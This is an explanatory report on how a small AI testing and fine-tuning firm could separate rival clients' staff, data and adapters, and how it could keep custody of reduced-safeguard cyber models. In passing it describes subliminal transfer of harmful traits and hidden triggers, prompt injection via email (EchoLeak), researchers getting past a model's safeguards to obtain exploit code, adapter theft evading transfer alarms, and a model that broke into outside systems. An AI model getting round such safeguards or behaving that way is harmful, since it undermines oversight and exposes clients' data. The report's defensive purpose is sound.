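Two well-known consulting scandals involved clients that did not compete. In one, a senior tax partner at PwC Australia advised the country's Treasury on planned laws against tax avoidance by multinational companies. Despite having signed confidentiality agreements, he passed information about the plans to colleagues, and the firm used it to seek work from companies the laws would affect. After the affair became public in 2023, PwC sold its Australian government consulting business for one dollar.

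The agreements were only promises, and PwC stood to make money if someone broke them. Separate login sessions would not have helped either, because the partner already knew the plans. PwC should have sent the Treasury someone who did not sell tax advice to multinationals, and kept that person away from colleagues who did.

McKinsey advised makers of opioid painkillers while it was also working for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines. In 2022 a congressional committee reported that some McKinsey consultants had worked for both the FDA and the drug makers. McKinsey replied that it had not advised the FDA on regulating particular drugs. If that is right, the FDA's secrets may have been of limited use to the drug makers. But an adviser whose other clients profit from weak regulation has a reason to be lenient about the regulator's failings, so entirely separate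 teams would not have solved the FDA's problem of impaired objectivity.

A contractor that sorts its clients by industry could easily miss such conflicts. Brewer and Nash suggested naming conflict classes after the business sectors in stock exchange listings, which works for market analysts. But a tax authority and the companies it taxes belong to different sectors, so this scheme would let the same person read the files of both. Checking every pair of clients for whether either could use the other's secrets against it is safer.

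The fictional firm should ask that about A and M. If the ministry is deciding whether to buy A's model, A would want to know what M found when it tried the model with some safeguards off. The two clients need separate staff. The obvious way to arrange this is to add M to the developers' class, which would then have three members. The firm would need at least three people instead of two, or six instead of four if it assigns two people to each client.

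That may be more separation than the firm needs. If B isn't trying to sell M anything, the same person can work for both. Capozucca and colleagues recall an argument by the computer scientist Lin that conflicts do not automatically pass from one party to the next. For example, an author may have a conflict with each of two readers who have none with each other. The firm can therefore list conflicts as pairs: A with B, A with M, and P with Q. One person can then take A and P and another can take B, Q and M, so two people are enough again. The firm has to update the list as business changes, and if B decides to bid for M's contract, it has to separate B and M as well.

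### Running a barrier with 12 people

A contractor can copy much of this cheaply if it starts before it has a conflict. The fictional firm could assign two people to A and two to B, and have them work for no one else. Three more could tune P's model, and another three could serve Q and M. That leaves a director and an office manager. The main drawback is that the best fine-tuning engineer can help only one of the banks.

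The arrangement also depends on what the firm needs to know to tune the banks' models. If A supplies confidential notes on tuning, both banks' teams will have read A's information, so the people working for Q can't also work for M. The firm would have to move M's work to B's testers. Small changes like this are easy to overlook, so somebody should check the list of pairs whenever a client supplies new material.

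In most small firms the director reads every report before it goes out, and so would see both A's and B's findings. Each team therefore needs its own lead with the authority to approve reports, while the director sees only hours, invoices and staffing. Robson Rhodes had to promise something similar, that the three people with the investors' secrets would not take part in any meeting about the case or vote on it. If the director is also the best tester, the director should join one of the teams and give up the right to see the others' work.

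A conflicts register should list each person who has seen a client's material, the client, the dates of first and last access, and the clients that the person may no longer serve. The office manager can fill in most of it from access logs, but meetings and telephone calls need entries too. The register should also include the system administrator, who may be able to open every file. The firm can bring in an outside administrator who works for none of the clients, or encrypt the files so that the administrator cannot read them.

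The register must also cover work for former employers. Sandhu notes that a new user who has already seen company secrets elsewhere should start with the restrictions that follow from them. LeBoeuf's trouble began when its newcomers' case conflicted with work the firm had done years before. An engineer who joins the fictional firm from developer B should not test A's next model in the first week. The firm needs only the project's name and end date to fill in the form, and it shouldn't ask the engineer for details of B's secrets.

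A cooling-off period is a set time that someone must wait after working for one client before working for its rival. Courts count the age of information in a firm's favour, as in LeBoeuf, but the seven or eight years in that case would be far too long for AI models, which developers replace within months. A single fixed period would also suit some information badly, because knowledge of a release date loses its value much sooner than knowledge of a failed training method. The firm could end the period six months after the person last opened client A's files or three months after the model's release, whichever is later, and add a year for anyone who saw how A trained the model. These figures are only a starting point for negotiation, since nobody has measured how quickly such knowledge loses its value.

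The waiting period should cause few staffing problems. Someone who leaves A's team can work for P straight away and only has to wait before joining B's or M's projects. With fixed teams, few people move anyway. Problems will arise mainly when a specialist resigns and the obvious replacement is on the rival's team.

Consent works best before the job starts, when the client can still refuse. KPMG never gave the prince a chance to refuse. A firm serving A and B can describe its barrier to both in advance, tell each client who is on its team, and confirm twice a year that the barrier is still in place, as LeBoeuf promised to do. If someone crosses the barrier by mistake, the firm should immediately tell the client whose secrets are at risk and give that client a say in whether the person can stay on the rival's project.

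Other parts of the professional model suit AI contractors much less well. KPMG had almost 5,000 staff in London and could put a project in a different building from the department it had to be isolated from. At the fictional firm, everyone uses the same kitchen. A's testers will notice when B's team works through the weekend and may guess that B is about to release something. Renting a second office would help, as it did for Virtuoso, but the two offices would still share a director.

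The restrictions could also last longer in this case. Those on the accountants at Robson Rhodes lasted until the lawsuits were over, which the judge expected to take about 18 months. Developers A and B will still be rivals when those tests are finished, and they may hire the firm again for their next models. Engineers on the two teams would have to avoid professional contact with each other for as long as the firm served both developers. They will find that hard because they are supposed to learn from one another, and the firm will be worse at testing if they do stay apart.

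The knowledge is also harder to keep within one team. The investors' secrets concerned one set of lawsuits, so a colleague on another case had little use for them. An engineer who has watched a frontier model fail may test every later model differently, without revealing anything about the first. If A has a training method that it can't risk B learning about, A can pay for a team that will work for no other developer for an agreed period, or withhold the method from the testers and accept a less informed test.

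## Technical separation of client data and fine-tuned models

Two teams that never speak to each other can still mix up their clients' data if they share a folder, a training machine or a backup. The fictional firm therefore has to separate the records of rival banks P and Q on its computers as well as among its staff.

### One job from upload to deletion

Suppose bank P sends the firm a file of 20,000 customer complaints, each with the reply that P wants the model to write. Someone could save the file in a folder that bank Q's team can open. The firm can prevent this by giving each bank its own storage account and encryption key. Encryption protects the file from a thief who takes the disk, but not from a person or program with permission to use the key. P can keep control of its key and withdraw the firm's access to it if P stops trusting the firm.

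Microsoft stores uploaded files in the customer's own cloud account, encrypts them and usually lets the customer add its own key. It says that neither OpenAI nor other customers can access them. The customer is whoever holds the account, so if the firm runs both banks' jobs in one account of its own, Microsoft's separation between customers does not separate P from Q. Each bank should open its own account and give the firm's engineers access to it.

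The training program then reads the file. If an engineer types the wrong file name, Q's records could train P's model, and the firm might not notice because the job would finish normally. The job should run under a login that can open only P's storage, so that trying to open Q's file produces an error. The firm should also record the file's digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the contents, so that it can show later which data it used. Records can remain on a rented machine's temporary disk after a job, so the operator has to clear the disk before the next client's job starts.

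While a fine-tuning job runs, OpenAI's service can send progress figures to a named project at Weights and Biases, an outside service that tracks training runs. The figures may be harmless, but a run's name and tags can reveal who the client is and what it is working on, so each client needs its own project there.

The fine-tuning job produces an adapter and often several checkpoints, which are copies saved partway through training. A late checkpoint may be almost as good as the finished adapter, so it needs the same protection. OpenAI's *Fine Tuning* lists commands for creating and deleting permissions on individual checkpoints.

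Good test questions come from real complaints, so testing exposes P's records again. If the firm uses another model to grade the answers, and that model's account keeps a history, using a separate account for each client prevents both banks' material from being stored together.

Once the tuned models are in use, a single copy of A's base model may serve both P and Q, with the server applying each bank's adapter to that bank's requests. If users can name the adapter they want, a typing error at Q could produce an answer from P's model, so the server should choose the adapter based on the user's login. The server may also cache recent work to save time on similar requests, and each bank needs its own cache.

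Logs of questions and answers can hold as much customer information as the training file, and engineers sometimes copy parts of them into error reports. Microsoft lets customers delete tuned models and training files at any time, but that doesn't delete copies on an engineer's laptop or in the firm's own backups. If the firm has encrypted all of P's files with P's key, destroying every copy of the key makes the backups unreadable. Deleting the complaints doesn't remove what the adapter learned from them, so the firm has to delete the adapter too or hand it over to P.

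### How small an adapter is

Full fine-tuning of an 8,192 by 8,192 weight matrix adjusts 67,108,864 numbers. A rank-16 adapter has two thin matrices, each 16 numbers wide, which together contain 2 × 8,192 × 16 = 262,144 numbers, or 0.39 per cent as many. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) also scales the product of the two matrices by α/r, where r is the rank and α is a setting that controls how strongly the adapter changes the model.

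If a model has 500 such matrices and stores each number in two bytes, the base model takes up about 67 gigabytes and the adapter 262 megabytes. The firm can easily keep each client's adapter under a separate key and delete one without touching the others. An adapter's small size also makes it easy to steal. Over a one-gigabit connection, the base model takes about nine minutes to copy and the adapter about two seconds, so an alarm for bulk transfers could miss the theft.

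A stolen adapter is most useful if its base model is open-weight, because the thief can download the base weights. An adapter for a closed model is of little use without the base weights or access to a service that will run the two together.

### Where to run the job

| | Developer or cloud company hosts the model | Firm works in a locked environment | Firm holds the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the base weights | The host | Whoever runs the environment | The firm |
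| Who has to protect P's records | The host, and the firm if it keeps a copy | Whoever runs the environment | The firm |
| What an engineer could take | Model answers and any local copy of the records | What they remember or photograph, and anything that passes the exit check | The records, the adapter and the base weights |
| Who can cut off access | The host | Whoever runs the environment | Nobody outside the firm can do so directly |

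With hosting, the firm sends P's file to the host and queries the tuned model there. Microsoft doesn't let customers download models tuned through its hosted service, so the firm has no copy of the model to lose. P has to trust the host with its records, but it may not have to trust the model's developer. Microsoft says it runs models on its own servers, with no connection to the developers while the models run, and doesn't share customers' logs with them. If P uploads the complaints itself, the firm may not need its own copy of them.

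Hurel and colleagues list "no-export environments" among the controls against model theft. Engineers in such an environment work through a remote screen on machines that A or P controls. They cannot download files, copy text out or reach the internet, and a reviewer checks anything that has to leave. This suits work in which engineers need to see A's weights or P's raw records but don't need to take them away. They could still photograph the screen. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) suggest showing some sensitive information on site to only part of an audit team, under a restrictive confidentiality agreement. A fine-tuning firm could do the same so that fewer people have a chance to photograph the material.

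The reviewer can inspect a progress chart but will struggle to inspect an adapter. A 262-megabyte adapter could hold about 87,000 pages of plain text, and nobody could find hidden text by reading its numbers. The adapter should therefore go straight to the machines that will serve it, without passing through the firm's computers. Somebody also has to check that the environment is sealed, which neither Anthropic nor Irregular did.

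Holding the weights gives the firm the most freedom to choose its methods. If the base model is open-weight, the firm needs to protect only the records, adapters and logs, and it can work on P's own machines so that no outside host receives the complaints. If A handed over the weights of a closed model, an intruder could steal them in a single break-in at the firm. Few firms of 12 people could afford the defences in the higher security levels that RAND, a US research organisation, has proposed for such weights.

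Hosting in each bank's own account leaves the firm with the least to protect, so it is the best choice when the host offers a good enough model. Such a model is getting harder to find as OpenAI closes its fine-tuning service.

### What secure enclaves prove

A secure enclave, or trusted execution environment, is a protected area of a computer's processor and memory. The chip encrypts the enclave's memory so that even the machine's administrator cannot read the data inside. Hurel and colleagues recommend enclaves for access to weights. In principle, the firm could use one to tune A's model on P's records without A seeing the records or the firm seeing the weights.

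A and P first agree on a training program and record its fingerprint. In a step called attestation, the chip loads the program, calculates the fingerprint again and signs it with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. A and P each check the signature and compare the fingerprint with the one they recorded. If both checks pass, A releases the key to its encrypted weights and P releases the key to its records. The program decrypts the weights and records inside the enclave, trains the adapter and encrypts it before it leaves.

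Attestation gives P good evidence that a genuine chip has loaded the approved program, but not that the program is safe. If the approved version copies every hundredth complaint into an ordinary log for debugging, the fingerprint will still match and those complaints will leak. Someone A and P both trust has to review the code initially and after every update, because any change produces a new fingerprint.

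An attacker outside the enclave may also learn something by measuring how long operations take or how much power the chip uses. Hurel and colleagues list these side-channel attacks as a possible way for people with access to the servers to steal a model. A and P also have to trust the chip's manufacturer. An enclave doesn't control what the finished model outputs, so a model that has memorised a complaint can reproduce it for users even when the enclave works perfectly.

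### What a tuned model can repeat

Hurel and colleagues cite evidence that researchers partly reconstructed the training data of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. This is narrower than the warning in a Fortune report that an outsider with the right prompts could extract any confidential file used to train a model (German (2026), in *These startups are racing to make AI safe*). Models are more likely to memorise text that appears often in their training data. A standard apology in 3,000 of P's replies will almost certainly reappear, while a complaint that occurs once is less likely to, but still might.

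The firm can test for memorisation by adding a few invented complaints with made-up account numbers before training. Afterwards, it gives the tuned model the beginning of each complaint and counts how often the model supplies the right number. If the model supplies any of them, real account numbers are probably at risk too. Even if it supplies none, a more persistent questioner might still extract real ones. Removing real names and account numbers before training is safer, since the model cannot memorise details that are not in the file.

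Hurel and colleagues also list differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can affect the result. The training software caps each record's influence on the weights and adds random noise. In the strictest version, adding or removing one record changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε, or about 2.7 when ε is 1. A smaller ε gives stronger protection but usually makes the model less accurate.

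This protects P's customers better than it protects P. It can help hide whether a particular person complained. But if 5,000 replies follow the same confidential refund policy, the model will probably learn the policy, and Q may be able to discover it by asking the model questions.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A model can also pass on its traits through training data that seems unrelated to them. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this effect, which they call subliminal learning, in 2025, and *Nature* published their study in April 2026. Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) summarises it.

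The researchers told a "teacher" model, GPT-4.1, to prefer a certain animal or tree, such as the owl, and had it produce data that contained only numbers. They then trained a "student" model on the numbers. When asked for its favourite, the student named the teacher's more than 60 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent for a student whose teacher had no favourite. The effect also appeared with computer code. When the teacher had harmful tendencies, its student produced harmful answers even though the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations.

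The effect occurred mainly when teacher and student were the same model. Cloud and colleagues acknowledged that a favourite animal is a simple trait and that they didn't know how the numbers transmitted it. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers one explanation, which is that an instruction to love owls shifts the teacher's internal activity in a certain direction, and a student built on the same model learns a similar shift from the teacher's output.

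More complex traits can also pass from a teacher model to a student model. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to count letters in a list of words with 95.2 per cent accuracy. After the researchers had filtered out material about counting letters or spelling, the teacher wrote 11,000 answers to unrelated instructions. Training on those answers raised the student's accuracy from 27.3 to 59.8 per cent, almost half of the teacher's gain. In an earlier version of the experiment, a student reached 44.1 per cent, while a control trained on answers from the untuned model stayed at 26.6 per cent.

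Dubiński and colleagues also trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained only on the teacher's number sequences answered 23.5 per cent of such prompts in French, but no prompts with men's names. However, the student learned one difficult prediction task only when it trained on the teacher's probabilities for possible next words, not on the text alone.

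A shared base model is not always necessary for subliminal learning. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested small Pythia and OLMo models. They counted the students that named the teacher's favourite animal with a higher probability than any control, and measured how much higher the probability was than in a matched control.

| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median gain among those students |
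|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Pythia models with the same starting weights but a different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia models that differ in both | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

The medians leave out the students that failed to beat the controls, so the typical effect between different models is even smaller than the table suggests. But there were exceptions, including one student that gained 61.1 points although its starting weights and data order both differed from its teacher's.

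Researchers disagree about how much this matters in practice. Nief and colleagues call subliminal learning a fragile side effect of LoRA, because in their tests it disappeared with full fine-tuning and usually faded when the system prompt changed. In one case, a student model named the wolf in 50.4 per cent of answers under the system prompt used in its training, but in only 12.9 per cent without a system prompt. Tang and colleagues found transfer with full fine-tuning, so the effect does not depend on adapters in every model. Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues found in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* that rewording the prompts or mixing data from several teachers mostly suppresses the effect. The fictional firm can take little reassurance from this fragility, because it uses adapters and may well keep the same system prompt from training to everyday use.

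P's and Q's models also share A's base model, and transfer is strongest between models with the same base. Suppose Q has too few examples and an engineer asks P's model to write 10,000 more. The write rule already forbids this, and deleting every mention of P from the text would not make it safe, because Q's model might still acquire part of a skill that P paid for, or a fault in P's model. These experiments transferred preferences, skills and hidden triggers, not documents. P's customer records are more likely to leak through P's model repeating them in the new examples. The firm should use A's untuned model to write the examples instead.

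P's model shouldn't grade Q's model either. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) found that a judge model's traits can reach a student model through the judge's scores alone, even though the student trains only on its own answers. They did not detect transfer when the judge was built on a different model from the student's.

Inherited traits are difficult to find afterwards. Earlier methods require the investigator to know which trait to look for, according to *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026). *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students can also pick up traits related to the teacher's, which a test for the original trait may miss. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes a newer method that identifies traits from the student's adapter without the training data, which Q might one day use to check an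 adapter it receives. For now, the firm would do better to record which model wrote each training file and refuse any file from another client's model.

### Searching several clients' files

A model can use a client's documents without being trained on them, so its weights don't change. In retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, software splits the documents into passages and converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It converts a user's question the same way, finds the passages with the closest numbers, and gives those passages to the model along with the question.

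US intelligence agencies are interested in this method because they restrict secrets to people who need them for their work, and an assistant trained on everything would break that rule. Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst, gave German the example of a colleague who covers Iraq but could ask for the real names of informants in Asia. In the systems German describes, that analyst's assistant searches only documents she may see. It cannot reveal secrets about China because they are neither in those documents nor in the model's training data. These systems often erase the questions and answers at the end of a session.

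Raymond has an interest in promoting this approach, since his company, Unstructured, prepares files for such libraries. But it has a clear advantage for the fictional firm, which can delete a document from the library if P withdraws it but cannot simply remove one complaint from an adapter. RAG is worse at teaching a model to write in P's style, so the firm may want to tune the model on cleaned examples and let it look up the rest.

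The firm should give each client its own library and have the software choose the library from the user's login before it searches. Putting all clients' files in one library and telling the model to ignore client Q's would be much weaker, because the model would still receive them and might use them. Labels on each passage are better than an instruction, but a single wrong label could expose Q's file to client P's team. The director shouldn't have an assistant that searches every client's files, because it would undo the barrier between the teams.

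Separate libraries also limit the damage from an attack. In 2025 security researchers found a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's files and messages, and named it EchoLeak. According to Hurel and colleagues, hidden instructions in an external email could make Copilot leak private data. Separate libraries would not stop such an attack, but it could expose only one client's files.

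### Screening jobs and retesting models

Fine-tuning can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards. Developers that host fine-tuning can therefore screen the training file for harmful examples before the job starts, then test whether the tuned model still refuses dangerous requests before releasing it to the customer. In 2026 OpenAI ran a refusal test on jobs that tuned GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-4o mini. The Future of Life Institute recorded that Anthropic's and Google's tuning services had safety measures, but gave no details. Hurel and colleagues also recommend sandboxed fine-tuning, which isolates the job from other systems.

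Screening the file is not enough, as Cloud and colleagues showed with filtered numbers. The retest should put the same requests to the base model and the tuned one, so that the developer can see what the tuning changed. If the base model refuses 294 of 300 dangerous requests and P's model refuses 270, the developer should hold P's model back until someone has found and fixed the cause. Even if a model refuses all 300 requests, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. That estimate applies only to requests like those in the test.

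P may object to the screening because it doesn't want A's staff to read its customers' complaints. An automated check can run where the data is stored and report to A only whether the file passed. It will probably flag some harmless complaints, since bank customers write about fraud and threats, but P's staff can review those.

A developer cannot enforce these checks on a firm that holds open weights. The Future of Life Institute found no tamper-resistant safeguards in any of the released models it listed, including Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek's R1. The firm therefore has to run the retest itself each time it changes the adapter, and should assign it to someone who did not tune the model.

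## Custody of models with dangerous capabilities

Developers sometimes switch off a model's safeguards for evaluators. Companies that defend software also want such a version, because the usual filters block much of their work. A firm with access to one needs custody rules that make someone responsible for the model, and for anything dangerous it produces, from the day work starts until the firm has returned or destroyed everything.

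### What the firm has to guard

A developer can make a reduced-safeguard model by switching off the filters around it, without changing its weights. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released one model under two names. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, had classifiers, which are separate AI systems that detect misuse. When a classifier flagged a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, or an attempt at distillation, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Claude Mythos 5, for a small group of organisations that defend software and infrastructure, was the same model without the cyber safeguards. Anthropic also planned a version for biologists with the biology and chemistry safeguards off and the cyber safeguards on, so that each group would get only the capabilities its work required.

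This arrangement lets the developer restore an account's safeguards at any time. But the classifiers are separate programs, so a thief who copied only Fable 5's weights would have something close to Mythos 5. The public model's weights therefore need as much protection as the restricted model's.

Some model versions are dangerous even when the filters are unchanged. "Helpful-only" models lack the usual safety measures and follow almost any instruction. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) cites a trial in which Anthropic measured how much such a version of Mythos Preview helped people with virology protocols. An evaluator may also train a model further on a dangerous task to find out the most a determined attacker could get from it. The resulting model can be more dangerous than any the developer intends to release, and there is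 rarely a good reason to keep it after the test.

The firm also has to secure its records of the software flaws the model finds. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that about 50 organisations using Mythos Preview had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and that checking, reporting and fixing them had become the bottleneck. Attackers who learn of a flaw can use it until the software's maintainers fix it and users install the fix, even if the firm closes the login they stole. If the fictional 12-person firm finds 40 flaws and the maintainers fix five a week, its list stays useful to attackers for at least eight weeks.

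Test results that show where A's safeguards fail need similar care. The firm can put the success rates in its report and keep the exact requests in a separate file that fewer people can open. The file becomes less dangerous once A fixes the weakness, although it may return in A's next model.

### Access programmes and their terms

Anthropic first offered Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, whose members it chose partly by how much damage an attack on them could do. In June 2026 it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, and estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect over 100 million people. New members had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. A larger programme can fix more software, but it also creates more logins to protect. An unauthorised group had already reached Mythos Preview through a contractor's access permissions.

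Security teams can now apply for access instead of waiting for Anthropic to choose them. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the newest Mythos model is open only to vetted organisations, through one programme for cybersecurity and another for the life sciences. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three tiers for cybersecurity:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
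|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Attacking systems with the owner's permission, writing code that exploits flaws | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Maximum number of users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None, because the US government helps review each application |

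Anthropic does its own identity checks. Individuals show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie, while organisations supply their registration details. For Red Team Access, a small testing firm without a recognised accreditation must have been registered for at least a year, employ at least two certified testers and show evidence of recent work. The fictional firm could probably meet these requirements.

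The security checks are weaker because they rely on attestation. Applicants for Red Team Access attest that they do background checks, manage their own devices and control outgoing network traffic. A false attestation gives Anthropic grounds to expel the firm, but Anthropic would have to detect it some other way.

Some of the rules are enforced automatically. Until December 15, 2026, Defense Access accepts API keys (the long passwords that programs use to log in) only if they expire within seven days. After that date, it accepts no API keys. On Anthropic's developer platform, every administrator counts towards the limit on users, presumably because administrators can give themselves access. If an organisation exceeds the limit, all its workspaces lose the extra capabilities until it removes someone.

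By default, Anthropic keeps prompts and answers for at least 30 days, because some attacks show up only across many requests. Automated systems look for misuse, and a small group of approved employees can read the exchanges these systems flag. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says that each time an employee does so, the access is recorded in a log that the employee cannot alter. The rules also apply to customers who use the models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, according to *Covered Models*. Some customers are exempt from data retention and can remain exempt for internal security work. Anthropic's filters still check these customers' requests as they arrive, but the company would have much less to examine if someone discovered misuse later.

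A member of the programme cannot pass its access on. It may work only on its own systems unless Anthropic separately approves a service for clients. In an approved "managed service", the firm's staff operate the model and give the client finished work they have reviewed, never the model's raw answers. A company that hires outside testers cannot lend them its access, so the testing firm must apply in its own name.

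OpenAI began with a wider programme. In April 2026, when about 40 organisations were getting Mythos Preview, OpenAI added tiers that gave users more powerful capabilities if they completed more thorough verification, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). The two companies' approaches have since become more alike. OpenAI's programme, now called Daybreak, has a lower tier, Blue, and a higher one, Red. OpenAI keeps GPT-6 Astra's standard safeguards in place for ordinary users and usually for Blue users, while Red users meet fewer refusals. GPT-6 Cyber, a more specialised model, requires both Red access and a separate approval.

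A Blue user who works inside a Red-approved workspace can also get Astra with fewer refusals, so the firm has to be careful about whom it adds to that workspace. A contractor could easily miss this exception.

OpenAI reviews each applicant's identity and intended work, and asks which workspace they will use. It holds users responsible for staying within the approved scope, so a firm approved to test its own systems would presumably have to ask again before testing a client's. When the programme began, OpenAI announced automated monitoring for suspicious cyber activity.

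### The directive of June 2026

Anthropic had to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days after releasing them, because of an export-control directive it received from the US government on June 12. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the directive, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

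The directive took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality as they logged in. An internet address shows roughly where someone is, but not their nationality. Anthropic therefore disabled both models for everyone, while its other models stayed available.

The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers who had got past Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software flaws for them and wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that weaker models could find the same flaws and that every model the company tested could write the same code. If that is right, the shutdown took very little away from attackers. But Anthropic was judging its own product, and it said the government's letter gave no details of the security concern, so outsiders had only Anthropic's side of the argument.

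Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The classifier also flags harmless programming requests more often. On June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", in a letter quoted by Fortune (2026). Four days later the department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned on July 1.

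Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the final letter also covered "deemed exports". Under US law, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country can count as exporting it. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) said it was still unclear what Anthropic had changed to address the department's concern about foreign nationals.

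The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the directive as the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the firm advised companies to find out which foreign employees and contractors could reach the models, including through software that sends requests automatically. For example, an engineer might use Claude through a programming tool without ever opening Claude itself.

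Under a similar order, a contractor with a list of verified users and their nationalities might be able to keep some of those users working. Keeping such a list would have been more practical for Mythos 5, which had few customers, than for Fable 5, which Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Because nationality is sensitive information, a firm should collect it only for the models that require it. Clients such as bank P would benefit more from having tested a replacement model in advance.

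### Lending a reduced-safeguard model to ministry M

A developer's programme determines who can use a model, but the contractor still has to control what its own people do with it. Delaney and colleagues analyse insider threats in terms of means, motive and opportunity. A model with reduced safeguards provides the means, background checks give some evidence of motive, and custody procedures mainly limit opportunity.

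Suppose defence ministry M wants to know whether A's current model could help an intruder move through a network like M's. The engineer who leads M's project first runs all 60 test tasks on the ordinary model, which attempts 45 and refuses 15. The engineer then writes a request to use a version without cyber safeguards for those 15. The biology safeguards stay on because the work doesn't involve biology.

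Two people who won't use the model have to approve the request, so one careless or bribed person can't open the model alone. The firm's director checks that the proposed users are free to work for M under the firm's conflict rules. An access officer at A verifies their identities and considers whether a less dangerous version would be enough. The request describes the type of task but leaves out details of M's network, because A hopes to sell M the model.

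The approval names two engineers. Each gets a separate account that works only with a physical security key and a laptop the firm manages. If they shared a login, the records could not show which of them had used it. The firm also lists any administrator who could open the model, even one who does not plan to.

The tests need ten working days, so A sets the accounts to close automatically at 6 p.m. on Friday, February 12, 2027. If the work runs late, both approvers have to agree to an extension. Reaching them on a Friday evening is inconvenient, but with automatic closure nobody has to remember to close the accounts.

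While the tests run, A's server records every prompt and answer, and the firm keeps its own record of who ran which task and when. The office manager can compare that record with the request. If the engineers planned to run each of the 15 tasks 20 times, there should be about 300 runs, so 900 would need an explanation.

A year would be a more sensible period than 30 days for the firm to keep its record, because a break-in can go undetected for months. Anthropic discovered only in September 2026 that one of its models had broken into outside systems in January. Since the transcripts may contain working attack code, they should stay encrypted with a key that takes two people to use. The office manager needs to see only the names, times and number of runs.

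When the tests end, the firm has no weights to return, because the model never left A's servers. The firm deletes attack code and stray transcripts from its laptops and wipes the test machines. If the model found a new flaw in widely used software, the firm reports it to the maintainers, and one named person keeps the details until there is a fix. If A had sent the firm a copy of the weights, the firm could wipe its disks and sign a statement that it had done so, but this would not prove that no other copy existed.

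On Monday, February 15, a colleague watches both engineers try to log in and records that the server refuses them. The colleague also tries any keys stored in the testing software, since a program can stay connected after its user has lost access. Afterward, A sends a list of the accounts that can still reach the reduced-safeguard version. These checks are better proof than an emailed statement that the accounts are closed, because they test what the server does.

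If A's terms resembled Anthropic's, the firm would also need approval to work for a client, and M would receive only the finished report. M's staff would have to apply separately to try the model.

Bank P doesn't need any of this, because it wants a model that answers complaints, and its engineers can do their work with the safeguards on. A filter may occasionally misclassify a customer's account of online fraud as a request to commit it. With an arrangement like Fable 5's, a weaker model would then answer, so P would still get a reply, though it might be slightly worse. The firm can report such errors to A, which is much safer than removing the filter.

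P's team could still get the reduced-safeguard version by accident if the firm set up its accounts badly. Anthropic advises customers to keep each kind of access in its own workspace, role or cloud account. But on its Team plans, cyber access applies to every user in the organisation, so P's engineers would receive it as soon as Anthropic approved it for M's engineers. M's two engineers may also work for bank Q, and they need ordinary accounts for that work.

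This much paperwork for a two-week test would be excessive for an ordinary model. If the firm required it for every login, people would probably start sharing accounts to save time.

### Security levels and the contractor's share of the cost

RAND defined five security levels in 2024 to help developers decide how well to protect their weights. Each level is meant to stop a stronger attacker than the level below it.

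| Level | Attackers it should usually stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional criminals looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Organised cybercrime groups and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking agencies and similar institutions |
| SL5 | The top agencies' highest-priority operations |

No company met SL3 in September 2024, according to Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024). That assessment is more than two years old, and developers have had strong reasons to improve their security since then.

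Developers' stated commitments are hard to translate into RAND's security levels. Delaney and colleagues quote OpenAI's safety framework, which says safeguards need to withstand malicious people inside and outside the company. Developers that signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI have also committed to protecting against insiders. These goals do not show that a company has reached SL3. Delaney and colleagues recommend that developers report their defences against insiders to regulators in confidence, because a published description could help a dishonest employee get round them. A contractor or client that wants to know a developer's level will therefore probably have to ask for it under a confidentiality agreement.

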